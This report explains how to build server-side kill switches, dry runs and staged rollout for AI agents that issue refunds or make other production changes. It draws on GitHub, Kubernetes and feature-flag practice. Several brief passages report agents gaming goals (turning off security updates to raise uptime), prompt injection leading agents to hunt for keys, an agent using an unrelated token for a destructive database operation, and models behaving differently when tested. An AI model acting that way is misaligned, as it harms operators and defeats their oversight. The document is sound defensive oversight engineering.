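# Server-side kill switches and staged rollout for AI agents that act in production

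## What a server-side switch and a staged rollout are

A server-side kill switch for an AI agent is a setting on the operator's own servers that blocks the agent's actions with lasting effects, such as payments, emails and deletions, while the rest of its work continues. A staged rollout gives the agent authority in steps, each depending on how it performed in the previous one. When operators connect an agent to live systems, they use the rollout to limit the damage its mistakes can do and the switch to limit how long those mistakes continue.

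An agent here is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies, describes such a system as a language model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes it as a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The harness carries out the model's requests, such as sending a refund, so it determines which actions can happen.

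### One refund, from the customer to the payment

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that can read orders, issue refunds, email customers and close accounts. The shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day and grants 600, at $40 on average, so it refunds about $24,000 a day. It also closes two accounts a day.

One morning a customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken and that she wants her money back. Her request takes this path:

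1. The client (the app, browser page or program on her side) sends the message to the shop's server, along with her login.
2. The server checks the login and puts together a text for the model: the refund policy, her message and a description of the four tools.
3. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. This one asks to read the order. The server looks the order up and sends the details to the model.
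4. The model replies with another tool call: refund this order, $40, item damaged.
5. The server checks the call. Is the order hers, did she pay $40, and has the shop already refunded it?
6. **The server reads the switch.** If refunds are on, it continues to the payment. If they are off, it records the refund it would have made and goes no further with it.
7. The server instructs the payment provider, and $40 moves.
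8. The server tells the model how the call came out, and the model writes its answer to the customer.

In code, the switch can be as small as this:

```
if refunds_enabled():
    result = payment_provider.refund(order, amount)
else:
    record_withheld_refund(order, amount)
    result = stub_response(order, amount)
```

The stub response is the reply the server sends the agent instead of the real result. The login check, the order lookup, the model's decision and the server's own checks all come before the "if", so they run the same way whether refunds are on or off. A run with refunds off therefore leaves a record of the exact refund the agent asked for and how the agent arrived at it. The switch also doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, because the server never sends the model an instruction to hold back. Homeland Security News Wire similarly argues that telling an agent to stop does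 little if its tools still work.

The refund is a side effect, meaning a lasting change outside the agent's own run. Emailing a customer and closing an account are side effects too, but reading an order is not. So the shop needs a check like the one above in three of its four tools. If only the refund tool has the check, the agent can still email the customer to say her money is on its way.

### Running with no effects, then with a few

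A shop usually runs several copies of its software at once: one for tests, one for rehearsals (staging) and one for real customers (production). An environment flag is a setting stored in one copy and read by that copy's code. The shop might leave refunds on in the test copy, where the payment provider is fake, and off in production.

*Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes several ways to control a feature flag, a setting that changes what software does without a change to its code. Staff can change a flag through an admin page while the system runs, or the server can decide afresh for each request. A simple on/off environment flag applies the same setting to every request in production, so letting the agent pay refunds for only 5% of customers requires a rule based on the customer. For example, the server can divide the customer number by 100 and turn refunds on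 if the remainder is below 5, so that each customer gets the same treatment every time.

In a dry run, every step executes except the final side effect. In shadow mode, the agent works on live requests and the server records what it would have done, while people or an older system do the real work. The two overlap, but "dry run" only means that the payment isn't made, while "shadow mode" also means that someone or something else is serving the customer. If the shop turned off the agent's refunds in production and had nobody else issue them, about 600 people a day would be waiting for money they were owed.

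A kill switch and a dry run have different purposes, even though a kill switch like the one in step 6 also turns every later refund run into a dry run. Baldur, a small software project that automates recovery from faults, has a separate control for each. Its documentation page *System Control* presents the kill switch as a tool for incidents and the dry run as a tool for adoption. The kill switch stops the automated recovery steps while the application keeps serving its users. The dry-run mode keeps evaluating every situation and logs the action it would have taken. In an emergency, an operator mostly wants the payments to stop, whereas the log is for an operator who is considering whether to trust an agent.

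After that comes the canary, a small share of real traffic on which a change takes effect before it reaches the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that a canary runs for a limited time and ends in an evaluation, in which engineers compare it with the traffic that did not get the change. For the shop, the arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | Who settles the requests | What the agent pays out in a day |
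|---|---|---|
| Dry run on made-up orders | Nobody, as there are no customers | Nothing |
| Shadow mode | Staff settle all 1,000 | Nothing, but the server records what it would have paid |
| Canary on 5% of requests | The agent settles 50, staff settle 950 | About 30 refunds, or $1,200 |
| Full release | The agent settles all 1,000 | About 600 refunds, or $24,000 |

Sending a new version only a small share of traffic limits the number of errors it can cause. In Google's worked example, a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests but receives 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%. A shop agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and decides 20% of them wrongly would make 200 bad decisions a day at full release and 10 in the canary.

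The analogy is imperfect because an agent's mistakes don't always produce errors. Google's example service returns an error code when a request fails, so engineers can count the failures. If an agent issues a refund it should have refused, the payment provider still reports success. Somebody at the shop has to review the agent's decisions, or the canary will seem healthy while it loses money. Rare actions are even harder to check because the canary handles so few of them. If the shop closes two accounts a day, a canary that handles 5% of closures will handle one every ten days on average.

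A canary limits how many customers the agent reaches, while a stage sets which actions it may take for them, what it may act on, the maximum amount and who must approve. At an early stage, the shop's agent might be allowed to issue refunds of up to $20, each with an employee's approval, but not to close accounts. Promotion moves the agent to a stage with more authority, and demotion moves it back to one with less.

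### Where the practice comes from

Server-side switches and staged rollouts predate their use with AI. In 2008 Facebook was about to add Chat to a site with tens of millions of users, and its engineers needed to know beforehand whether the servers could handle the load. Most of that load came from keeping every user informed of which friends were online, rather than from sending messages. A Facebook engineer gave the worst-case load of the simplest design as the average number of friends, times the number of users at the peak, times the rate at which people come and go. With 200 friends each, three million people online and one change of status per person every ten minutes (illustrative round numbers), that makes a million notices a second. He called the simple design untenable. The team built another and needed to test it at full scale.

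They did so with what they called a "dark launch". Facebook pages in real users' browsers connected to the new chat servers, checked which friends were online and simulated sending messages, all without showing anything on the screen. The team fixed the bugs this revealed, then turned on the visible part for an audience that the engineer put at 70 million. According to Adweek's *Facebook Chat*, the visible release was gradual too, going first to employees, then to users in school networks, then to those in regional networks, and then to everybody.

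The 2008 launch already included both a period in which the system ran without its visible effect and a release in steps. Usage of the terms has since changed. *Dark Launching* (2020) defines the term as having existing users' activity trigger new back-end behaviour without the users being able to tell, and criticizes the term's current use for canaries and other partial releases as well. The same article describes a variant nearly the same as shadow mode, in which old and new code both handle a request, engineers compare the results, and the user sees only one answer.

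Gradual release became routine at large companies. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* says that almost all updates to its services go out in stages, for instance to a few machines in one data centre, then to the whole centre, then everywhere, with a period of observation between stages. Google's flag systems typically expand a change to 1–10 percent of users before going further, and engineers can immediately revert any change without affecting the others.

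### What an agent changes

The dark launch tested whether Facebook's machines could handle millions of chat messages. The engineers already knew what the code would do with each one. The shop's agent handles only 1,000 requests a day, which is a trivial load, but no one knows in advance what it will decide.

An agent gets a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps, whereas ordinary software makes a payment by following steps that a programmer wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and may find shortcuts that meet the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because updates cause restarts. Similarly, an agent told to keep the shop's complaints down might grant every refund request, because customers who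 get refunds don't complain. Granting the 400 requests that the shop now refuses each day would cost another $16,000 a day, at the same average refund.

The choice can also differ from one run to the next. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, believes agents can carry different risks from conventional software because their behaviour may depend on probabilistic model outputs, which are not fully fixed in advance. The agent might give a refund for the broken lamp in one run and ask for a photograph in another. One clean dry run is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary code. If the agent mishandles a certain request one time in 50, ten dry runs of that request would all come out clean about 82% of the time.

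Another difference is that an agent chooses its next step based on what the server returns, whereas the simulated messages of 2008 were there to put load on the servers, and nothing had to act on the outcome. A stub response can therefore lead the agent to take different steps than it would after a real refund, which can limit how much a dry run teaches.

The switch works however the model reasons, because the payment code runs on the server. The shop's agent has four tools, and a refund has to go through one of them. This holds as long as the tools are narrow. If the agent also has a tool that runs any command on the server, it may reach the payment provider by a route that has no switch.

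### What people mean by "kill switch"

The term "kill switch" already had a use in ordinary operations. Hodgson applies it to long-lived flags that let staff turn off non-vital parts of a site under heavy load, such as a panel of recommendations on the home page, while the rest of the site stays up. Turning off an agent's side effects works the same way. The shop's agent still reads orders and drafts decisions, but it stops making payments.

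Security companies, by contrast, mostly use "kill switch" to mean stopping a running agent. CrowdStrike announced one on 3 November 2026. It terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. The two kinds of product overlap. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists a rival from Straiker that can take an agent offline altogether or only revoke its access to particular tools. Revoking tool access is close to what the shop does in step 6.

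Legislators tend to use "kill switch" to mean shutting down a model for everyone who uses it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest providers to be able to do this. A shop that rents its model from a provider could not shut the model down for other users. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, said that a universal switch is close to impossible today and advised companies to control their own agents.

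From here on, "kill switch" means the server-held setting that turns off an agent's side effects. This report uses the separate terms "stopping the agent" and "model shutdown" for those actions.

For the shop, the kill switch is usually the better first move because it stops the damage while the shop keeps collecting evidence. It fails when an effect can happen without going through the switch. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a third-party component in a system that sorts support tickets and uses it to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A switch on the support agent's refund tool would not stop those neighbouring agents, so the operator would have to stop agents and cut their access.

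Stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out. If the shop stops its agent a second after step 7, the $40 may still go out.

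## Where to put the switch and who can see it

The refund switch protects the shop only if every refund the agent can cause passes through it. To place the switch, the shop lists the agent's side effects, finds the last point on its server that each one passes through, and puts the check there. It then tests that no other route leads to the same effect.

### Listing the effects and placing the checks

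The shop's agent has three tools with side effects, but using them can set off other effects too. When the agent refunds the $40 lamp, the payment provider emails the customer a receipt. The provider also sends a webhook (an automatic message between companies' servers) to the shop's server, which then marks the order as refunded. If the provider doesn't respond in time, a retry job sends the refund again a few minutes later. The agent may also start a second agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of a task, and the sub-agent may have its own tools.

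Some effects begin when an agent writes a harmless-looking record that another system acts on. Suppose the shop runs a nightly job that closes every account tagged "duplicate". An agent that can add tags can then close accounts, even with the account tool switched off. Comments can also trigger actions. On GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code, mentioning certain bots in a comment can start them. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, its agent system scans the agent's text for such mentions and by default disables all but the first ten. A tool that fetches web pages belongs on the list too, since the address it requests can carry customer data out of the shop.

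For the shop, the list might look like this:

| Side effect | What can set it off | Last point on the shop's server |
|---|---|---|
| $40 leaves the shop's account | Refund tool, retry job, sub-agent | The function that calls the payment provider |
| The provider emails a receipt | A completed refund | The same function, since there is no receipt without a refund |
| The shop emails the customer | Email tool, automatic order notices | The outgoing mail queue |
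| An account closes | Account tool, nightly job that reads tags | The function that closes accounts |
| The customer reads the agent's answer | The end of a run | The code that posts answers in the chat |

The checks belong at the points in the last column. Suppose a $40 refund times out at 10:00, the server schedules a retry for 10:05, and an operator turns refunds off at 10:02. The retry doesn't go through the refund tool, so a check there would let the $40 go out at 10:05, while a check immediately before the call to the payment provider would stop it.

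A check that late also applies to the shop's staff, because they use the same payment function. Blocking every caller would stop them from paying refunds by hand just when the agent can't. So the server has to label each request with whoever started it, and retries and sub-agents have to inherit that label. The server should take the label from the login or the running job, never from the model's text, and should treat any request without a label as the agent's.

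The server also has to read the switch again for each action. AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), an account of a talk by the backend engineer Sachin Gupta, warns against reading a flag only when a conversation starts, because conversations already under way will miss any later change to it. Gupta also warns that a check at the entry point covers the parent agent but misses a sub-agent that calls tools directly. His evidence is a handful of incident accounts and a simulation, so this is an engineer's advice rather than a measured result, but engineers can easily check their own code for both problems.

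To test the placement, the shop can connect its test copy to a fake payment provider that counts the calls it receives. Staff turn refunds off and send the server 100 ready-made refund calls, so that the result doesn't depend on what the model decides. The counter should stay at zero, and the server's record should list 100 withheld refunds. Staff then repeat the test with refunds on, and the counter should reach 100. Without this second run, a zero could mean that the calls never reached the payment code. The retry job needs its own test. With refunds on, staff make the fake provider time out so that a retry joins the queue, then turn refunds off and wait.

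Such a test covers only the routes somebody thought of. To find others, the shop can look for every program that holds the payment provider's key, because each can issue a refund. An old reporting script with a full-access key is a second route if the agent can run it.

### Four places for the control

The shop could try to block refunds in the prompt, the client, the process that runs the agent, or a separate service that alone holds the credentials for making changes.

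| Place | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt ("issue no refunds today") | Nothing, though it makes attempts rarer | That the model follows the instruction, or that a customer's message doesn't override it |
| The client | That this version of this page offers no refund | Anything about older versions, edited pages, retries, or programs that contact the server directly |
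| The agent's own process | That a tool call reaching the check stops there, whatever the model wrote | That no code or sub-agent in that process uses the payment key without the check |
| A separate service with the only write credentials | That the agent can cause a refund only through the service | That the refund is correct, or that nobody has given the agent a second key |

A ban in the prompt also makes a dry run less useful. The shop wants to learn which refunds the agent would issue, and it will learn very little about that from an agent told to issue none.

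Whether to put the switch in the agent's own process or in a separate service depends on what else the agent can do. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the programs in one of its automation jobs share access to secrets by default. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or bug report that the agent reads (prompt injection). If the agent can run commands, those instructions can lead it to search configuration files and logs for keys. AI Engineer relays a report of a similar case without an attacker, in which a coding agent at Pocket OS took an unrelated access token from another file and used it for a destructive database operation.

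The shop's agent has four narrow tools, so a check in its own process would be reasonable protection. I would want the separate service in place before the agent got any tool that runs code.

A control in the agent's process can also cover less than its name suggests. GenBrain AI, a small vendor, describes in *How to Safely Test AI Agents in Production* an environment variable that puts its agents' work loop into dry-run mode. The vendor names two components that the variable switches to logging only: a gate that can keep a session from ending, and a watchdog that inserts instructions into the prompt. Neither sends emails or merges code, so an operator relying on the variable would have to check separately whether it stops those actions.

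### How GitHub separates the agent from its writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a well-documented example of the separate service. It runs an AI agent when something happens in a repository, which is where a project keeps its code. When a user opens an issue (a bug report or a request), for instance, the agent might label it, comment on it or propose a code change, which GitHub calls a pull request. The work goes through these steps:

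1. The agent runs in a job that can read the repository but cannot change it.
2. To open an issue, the agent calls a tool. A gateway program checks the format of the call and adds it to a file.
3. After the agent finishes, a separate job starts a second agent on the same AI engine, with instructions to search the file for leaked secrets and malicious code and to return a pass or a fail. This job has no write access either.
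4. If the file passes, a job with write permission reads it, applies the operator's limits and filters, and makes the changes.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that the agent never hold a credential that can write to GitHub, and it names a script that searches workflow files for violations. The specification is a working draft by the team that builds the system, so it is good evidence of the design but weaker evidence of how well the design withstands attack. GitHub's *Security Architecture* acknowledges that this separation of steps does not protect against someone granting the wrong permissions.

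The shop could copy the separation by keeping the payment key away from its agent, but it probably could not copy the timing. GitHub's agent finishes before its changes happen, so it cannot react to their results. A customer in a chat expects an answer within seconds, so the shop's refund service would have to act during the conversation, one call at a time.

**Staged mode** is GitHub's name for a dry run of this system. GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains that when an author adds the line `staged: true` to a workflow's settings, the agent does all of its work but the last job skips the changes. In their place it writes a preview into the run's summary, with the title, text and labels of each issue it would have opened. The author can also set this for one type of output at a time:

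```
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    staged: true      # preview only
  add-comment:        # takes effect
```

For the built-in outputs, staged mode removes both the action and the permission to perform it. GitHub gives the staged parts of the last job only the read access they need for their checks, so if a bug made one of them attempt a change anyway, it would lack permission.

This setting is better suited to trying out a workflow than to emergencies, which call for a single click. The setting is a line in the workflow's source file, so to change it, the author has to edit the file and recompile it into the version that runs.

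### The job that has to check for itself

GitHub's protection is weaker for custom jobs, which authors write to reach services that the built-in outputs don't cover, such as Slack. A custom job still runs in staged mode. GitHub sets the environment variable `GH_AW_SAFE_OUTPUTS_STAGED` to "true", and the author's code has to check it and skip the real action. Otherwise, the job takes that action while the built-in outputs only produce previews.

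The omission is easy to make. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* opens with a complete example job that posts the agent's message to Slack, and later gives a longer one that comments on a page in Notion, a note-taking service. Both jobs hold the secret they need to post, and neither reads the variable. A short note further down tells authors to check it. Someone who copied the Slack example, turned on staged mode and ran the workflow would see tidy previews for the issues while a real message arrived in Slack. The missing lines are few:

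```
if [ "$GH_AW_SAFE_OUTPUTS_STAGED" = "true" ]; then
  echo "Would send to Slack: $MESSAGE"
  exit 0
fi
```

Even with these lines, the job sends the message whenever the variable is missing or the author has misspelled its name. It is safer to withhold the Slack secret from the job during trials. GitHub's built-in outputs for Jira, a task tracker, write their staged previews without any credentials. An operator can therefore test the workflow by removing every outside secret and running it in staged mode. The built-in outputs will still produce previews, and a custom job that tries to act will fail visibly. For later runs, GitHub lets authors keep secrets in a protected environment, where a job gets them only after a reviewer approves.

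Besides custom jobs, authors can add short scripts that run inside the job that has write permission, and GitHub also lets them add their own steps and whole jobs to a workflow. People with admin or maintainer access can replay an earlier run, which applies the actions recorded in its file as if that run had finished normally. Before relying on staged mode, a team should test what happens when somebody replays a staged run.

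The list of routes also changes over time. In March, GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced that workflow authors could offer the agent any GitHub Action, a packaged piece of automation, as a tool. Existing workflows didn't gain a route until an author added one, but a list of side effects written in February would no longer have covered everything an author could add. The shop should redo its list whenever it adds a tool or updates the software that runs the agent.

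### Why the client should not see the flag

If the refund flag stays on the shop's server and the server decides whether to allow refunds, the switch covers every version of the app at once, and customers can't override it by editing the page. If the server instead sent the flag to the browser and relied on the page to hold back refund requests, a customer could edit the page and send one anyway. Phones with last year's app would also keep sending requests because that version doesn't check the flag, and the shop would have to release a new version and wait for people to install it.

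Keeping the setting from the client also makes the dry run more realistic. The client sends the same message about the broken lamp whether refunds are on or off, so the agent gets the same requests it would get in live operation. If the page hid its refund button during the dry run, the shop would be testing its agent on the unusual customers who typed out a request anyway.

The server-side switch works even if customers know its state. A customer who learned that refunds were off still couldn't get one, because the server would withhold the payment. Showing a flag to the client is fine when the flag only controls how the page looks. The JavaScript sample in *Kill Switches*, a guide from Datadog, which sells monitoring and feature-flag software, reads the flag with a library made for web pages. That suits a switch that hides a broken panel.

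The requests also stay the same only until the customer gets an answer. If she is told her refund is delayed, her next message will probably be about the delay. If she is told it has been paid but no money arrives, she will write again a few days later with a complaint that would never have arisen in live operation.

### What the customer is told

The agent's answer to the customer is also a side effect, and the easiest one to forget. With refunds off, the agent may still write "your refund has been issued", and the client will display this false statement like any other answer. A full day of this in production would mislead about 600 people. What the server returns after a withheld action determines whether the agent treats the payment as made, but the shop has to decide what the customer reads in either case.

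In a dry run, the server can withhold the agent's reply as well as the refund, recording them together and posting neither. This prevents side effects, but the customer gets no answer, so it only works if somebody else replies to her or if there is no customer, as with made-up orders.

The shop can have an employee handle the request, as in shadow mode. The customer gets a true answer and her money, and the shop can compare the employee's decision with the agent's. This takes as much staff time as the old system did. At three minutes each, 1,000 requests a day take 50 hours.

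Or it can tell the customer. AI Engineer describes a scenario in which an operator turns off the email tool mid-conversation, and the agent replies that it can't send emails at the moment but can draft one for the customer to copy. The shop's agent might say, "We have your request, and a colleague will confirm the refund by tomorrow." This is the quickest remedy in an emergency, when nobody has scheduled extra staff, but it reveals the mode to the customer. The message is also honest only if a colleague does confirm by tomorrow, so the withheld refunds have to go into a queue that somebody works through.

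For planned trials, I think the second remedy is the right default, with the agent's own answer held back. The third is better for sudden shutdowns. Under any of them, the server should write the sentence about the refund, and only after the payment provider has confirmed the payment. When refunds are off, there is no confirmation, so the server won't write the sentence. The agent could still promise a refund in its own words, so the shop also has to check the rest of the text or hold it back.

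GitHub's settings can produce the same kind of false statement. In the example above, pull requests are in preview while comments take effect, so the agent could post a comment announcing a pull request that doesn't exist. As a partial remedy, GitHub lets an agent mark one action as dependent on another, and the system then carries out the dependent action only if the other has succeeded. A staged action doesn't count as a success, so a comment that depended on the pull request would not appear. But this is weaker than a rule on the server because the mark is optional and the agent has to supply it.

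### When the server cannot read the flag

The server may fail to read the switch because the flag service is down, the server has just started, or a programmer has misspelled the flag's name. The code then uses a fallback value, which someone has to choose in advance.

Datadog recommends `True`, which leaves the feature on, so that a connection problem doesn't turn it off by accident. That is sensible for most of a website. If the panel of recommended products disappears every time the flag service is briefly unreachable, the shop loses sales and gains nothing.

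A payment needs the opposite. Suppose the agent has started granting every request, so that about 400 of its 1,000 refunds a day are wrong, and an operator turns refunds off. Then the servers restart while the flag service is unreachable, and it stays unreachable for three hours. With `True` as the fallback, the agent resumes paying and issues about 50 wrong refunds, worth $2,000, while the operator believes it has stopped. With `False`, it issues no refunds. The drawback of `False` is that on an ordinary day the same three-hour outage would delay about 75 correct refunds. The shop can pay those later the same day, whereas getting money back from 50 customers is slow and may be impossible.

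Withholding the action when the switch cannot be read is called failing closed. In code it takes a few lines:

```
def refunds_enabled():
    try:
        return flags.read("agent_refunds", fallback=False) is True
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The first `False` covers a flag that the service can't find or deliver. The words `is True` reject any other value, such as an empty one or the text "yes". The last line covers a crash while reading the flag. Many flag libraries also cache the last value they received, so the shop should set an age limit on the cache. Otherwise, a server that has lost contact with the service could keep using an old "on" indefinitely.

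It also helps to name the flag after the permission. If `agent_refunds` goes missing, the agent has no permission and the payment stops, whereas if `disable_agent_refunds` goes missing, nothing is disabled and the payment proceeds. GitHub's variable for custom jobs has the second form, and staged mode as a whole is off unless an author turns it on. GitHub is stricter elsewhere. If a workflow with a limit of three new issues asks for four, it gets none, because the system rejects the whole group.

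The same reasoning applies to approvals. GenBrain AI reports that its agents skip an action if no human approves it within two minutes. The company first set the limit at fifteen minutes but shortened it because waiting agents held up the others at night.

Failing closed is wrong for some actions. If the shop's agent also froze accounts that a thief had taken over, blocking freezes during an outage would help the thief. For each action on its list, the shop should choose the fallback whose mistakes it could more easily repair.

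### Flag or code, and who may change it

If staff can change a flag in seconds, they can also do it by mistake. The alternative is to fix the value in the program's code, so that turning the action on requires an edit, a colleague's review and a new release.

*I Hardcoded the Kill Switch* (Romitelli, 2026) describes a switch that combines a constant in the code with an environment flag. Romitelli's recruiting assistant had begun to ask users so many clarifying questions that it slowed their work, and he wanted to be sure that nobody would turn that behaviour back on for a quick test. The constant controls whether anyone may enable the behaviour, the flag controls whether it is on, and both must be true for it to run. If somebody sets the flag while the constant is false, the program won't start, which makes the mistake obvious.

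The combination makes turning the behaviour on slow and deliberate, which is what the shop wants for payments. Turning it off has to stay fast, but his version requires a restart because the program reads its environment flag only when it starts. The refusal to start is also risky, since one wrong setting could take down the shop's whole chat. For refunds, I would keep the constant, replace the environment flag with one that the server reads before every payment, and have a conflict raise an alarm while refunds stay off. For closing accounts, which the agent may not do at all in its first weeks, the constant alone is enough.

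Permission to change the flag should follow the same asymmetry. Anyone on duty, including a support manager who isn't an engineer, should be able to turn refunds off without asking, because a needless stop only delays a few refunds. Turning them back on should take two people, one of whom has looked at why they were turned off. The agent should not be able to turn the flag on or off, so its process can't have a login for the flag service or permission to edit the file that stores the setting.

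Each change needs a log entry that records the person, the time, the old and new values, the reason, and the copy of the server it applied to. In AI Engineer's scenario with the email tool, the log also lists the conversations under way at that moment, so the shop can see whose requests the change interrupted. Gupta recommends alerting the responsible staff every time somebody uses a kill switch, because customers are left waiting if nobody notices.

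The log of changes isn't enough on its own to reconstruct what happened, because a server may have been using a fallback or an old value at the time. So each time the server pays or withholds a refund, it should also record the switch value it read. A reviewer can then tell which refunds went out because the switch was on and which were withheld because the server couldn't read the switch.

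## What a disabled action should return

When the server withholds the $40 refund for the lamp, the agent's next step depends on the stub response. If the stub returns an error, the agent might try again, offer store credit or ask the customer to phone. If it returns a confirmation, the agent will probably write her a friendly message and finish.

The right reply depends on why refunds are off. In an emergency the agent is talking to real customers, so the server should return the truth, which is that refunds are unavailable and the request is in a queue for staff. A dry run is supposed to show an ordinary day, so the reply should look like an ordinary refund:

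```
{"refund_id": "rf_90417", "order": 5512, "amount": 40.00, "status": "succeeded"}
```

A plain on/off setting doesn't specify whether the server should send the error or the imitation, so the switch needs a third value, "dry run". If the server can't read the switch, it should treat it as "off".

The imitated result is false, and it is harmless only while the server also withholds the agent's answer to the customer. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, the shop must also delete its notes from dry runs, or the agent may tell the customer next week that she already has her money.

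Errors need the same care. If the customer's card account has closed, the agent should ask how else to pay her. An agent that receives only "request failed" would more likely retry. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a test of agents on personal applications, compared two ways of imitating the applications' servers. The simpler one returned generic error messages where the real server would have sent a specific error code and format. The other, written in code, reproduced the structure of the real replies and scored roughly three times as high on both measures of similarity to them.

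### How Kubernetes does it

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many machines. Engineers send requests to its API server, which stores a description of each program, and other components then make the machines match the description. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for its dry run, sets the goal that the reply should be as close as possible to a real one. A dry run goes like this:

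1. The caller adds `dryRun=All` to an ordinary request to create, change or delete something.
2. The server fills in default values and validates the result, as it always does.
3. The admission controllers run too. These are plug-in checks that can alter a request or refuse it.
4. The storage layer returns success without saving anything.
5. The server sends back the finished object with the normal status code.

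A server-side dry run does everything a real request does except save the result, so it catches real mistakes. A request to create an object that already exists returns the error `AlreadyExists`, and a request to update a missing one returns `NotFound`. An older kind of dry run worked on the engineer's own machine and caught less. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* explains that this older version never contacted the server, so it skipped every check that exists only there.

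Some values can't be right in a dry run. The server normally gives each new object a random unique ID, so an ID from a dry run would differ from the one in the real run. Kubernetes leaves the ID and any generated name empty to avoid confusion. It does fill in the creation time, which is harder to misuse.

The checks can themselves have side effects. The quota check, for instance, changes a team's remaining allowance before anyone knows whether the request will succeed, so a carelessly implemented dry run would use up real allowance. The design requires Kubernetes' developers to review the built-in checks and fix any with side effects. Third-party checks, which run as separate services, must declare that they support dry runs. If one hasn't, the server rejects the whole request with `400 Bad Request` and never calls the check. GitHub's protection for custom jobs is weaker, because a job acts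 for real if its author forgot about staged mode.

The shop could have the same problem with a fraud service that counts refund requests per customer. Three dry runs of one request might make an honest customer look like someone who claims refunds too often, and the service could then block her real refund. The shop should find out whether the service can ignore marked requests, and leave the dry run off until it can.

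The shop can't copy the design exactly, because a Kubernetes caller asks for the dry run, but the shop's operator imposes it on an agent that expects a real refund. An engineer who typed the option won't be surprised by an empty ID, but an agent may take a refund without a number for a failure, so the server has to invent one, like `rf_90417` above. A prefix such as `dry_` would be convenient for staff, but it would reveal to the agent that the refund isn't real. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. It is better for the server to keep a private list of the numbers it has invented, so that it can answer if the agent looks one up and raise an alarm if one appears in a live request.

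When an operator turns on the dry run, the shop should also check that its services support it, and refuse to enable it if they don't. A Kubernetes caller can act on the `400` it receives, but the agent would only receive an error that live operation never produces.

Even a faithful dry run stops before the server saves anything. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide to a system that runs on Kubernetes, explains that the components that act on stored objects then do nothing, no programs start, and the server contacts no outside system. A description can therefore pass even if the program it names can't be downloaded. In the shop, a dry run would leave out everything that follows the payment, which means the provider's confirmation, the receipt and the change to the order.

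### One lamp, two refunds

Kubernetes handles each dry-run request independently. Two dry-run requests to create the same new object both succeed because the first doesn't save the object, while the second of two real requests would fail. This difference can cause problems for an agent that takes several steps in a row, though it hardly matters to an engineer checking one file.

Suppose the shop's stub returns "succeeded" and changes nothing else:

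1. The agent reads order 5512, which shows $40 paid and $0 refunded.
2. It asks for a $40 refund. The server's checks pass, and the server records a withheld refund and returns "succeeded".
3. Before it answers the customer, the agent rereads the order to confirm. The order still shows $0 refunded.
4. The agent concludes that the refund failed and asks for it again.
5. The server checks whether the shop has already refunded this order. The check reads the same record, finds $0 and passes, so the server records another withheld refund.

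The log now shows $80 refunded for a $40 lamp. A reviewer would blame the agent for paying twice, although it responded sensibly to contradictory information. In production, the order would have shown $40 refunded once the provider confirmed the payment, and the server would have refused a second refund. If the agent rereads the order after one refund in ten and always requests the refund again, a day's log would contain 60 false repeats in addition to the 600 refunds. At $40 each, they would overstate the payout by $2,400.

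The contradiction can also hide mistakes. An agent that finds $0 might give up and pass the case to a colleague. The shop would then never see the email the agent writes after a successful refund, in which it might mistakenly promise a free replacement as well.

GitHub's system avoids the problem by making the agent's changes only after the agent has finished. Under GitHub's specification, the gateway returns a plain "success" as soon as it has recorded a requested change, so a staged run should look the same to the agent as a live one. To mention an issue it has asked to open, the agent uses a temporary ID that starts with `aw_`, and the job that makes the changes replaces it with the real issue number. Because the agent gets no real results during the run, SSW, a software consultancy, advises splitting steps that depend on each other's results into separate workflows.

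### Keeping later reads consistent

A shop whose agent has to act during the conversation can choose among four remedies.

| Remedy | What the agent sees after its refund | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run at the first write | Nothing, because the run is over | Almost none | Later steps stay untested |
| Temporary layer that remembers simulated writes | The order with $40 refunded | Every read has to go through the layer | The shop may copy a rule wrongly |
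| Disposable copy of the shop's system | An order that the shop's own code has changed | A second system, with protection for customers' details | The copy goes out of date |
| Payment provider's test mode | A reply from the provider's own software | A matching test payment for each order | Real cards and payments don't exist there |

Ending the run is the easiest way to start. When the agent refuses a request, the shop sees the full outcome except the wording of the reply. When the agent tries to issue a refund, the shop sees which refund it chose. Ending the run also can't produce a false repeat. The shop will need another method once it wants to know what the agent does after a refund.

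The temporary layer can be small. When the agent reads an order, the server adds the refunds it has withheld during that run:

```
def read_order(order_id, run):
    order = copy(orders.get(order_id))
    for refund in run.withheld_refunds(order_id):
        order.refunded += refund.amount
    return order
```

The `copy` is needed because changing the original could save a simulated refund to the real order. The server's own checks have to read orders through the same function. In the example, the agent would then find $40 refunded in step 3, and if it requested the refund again anyway, the server would reject the request.

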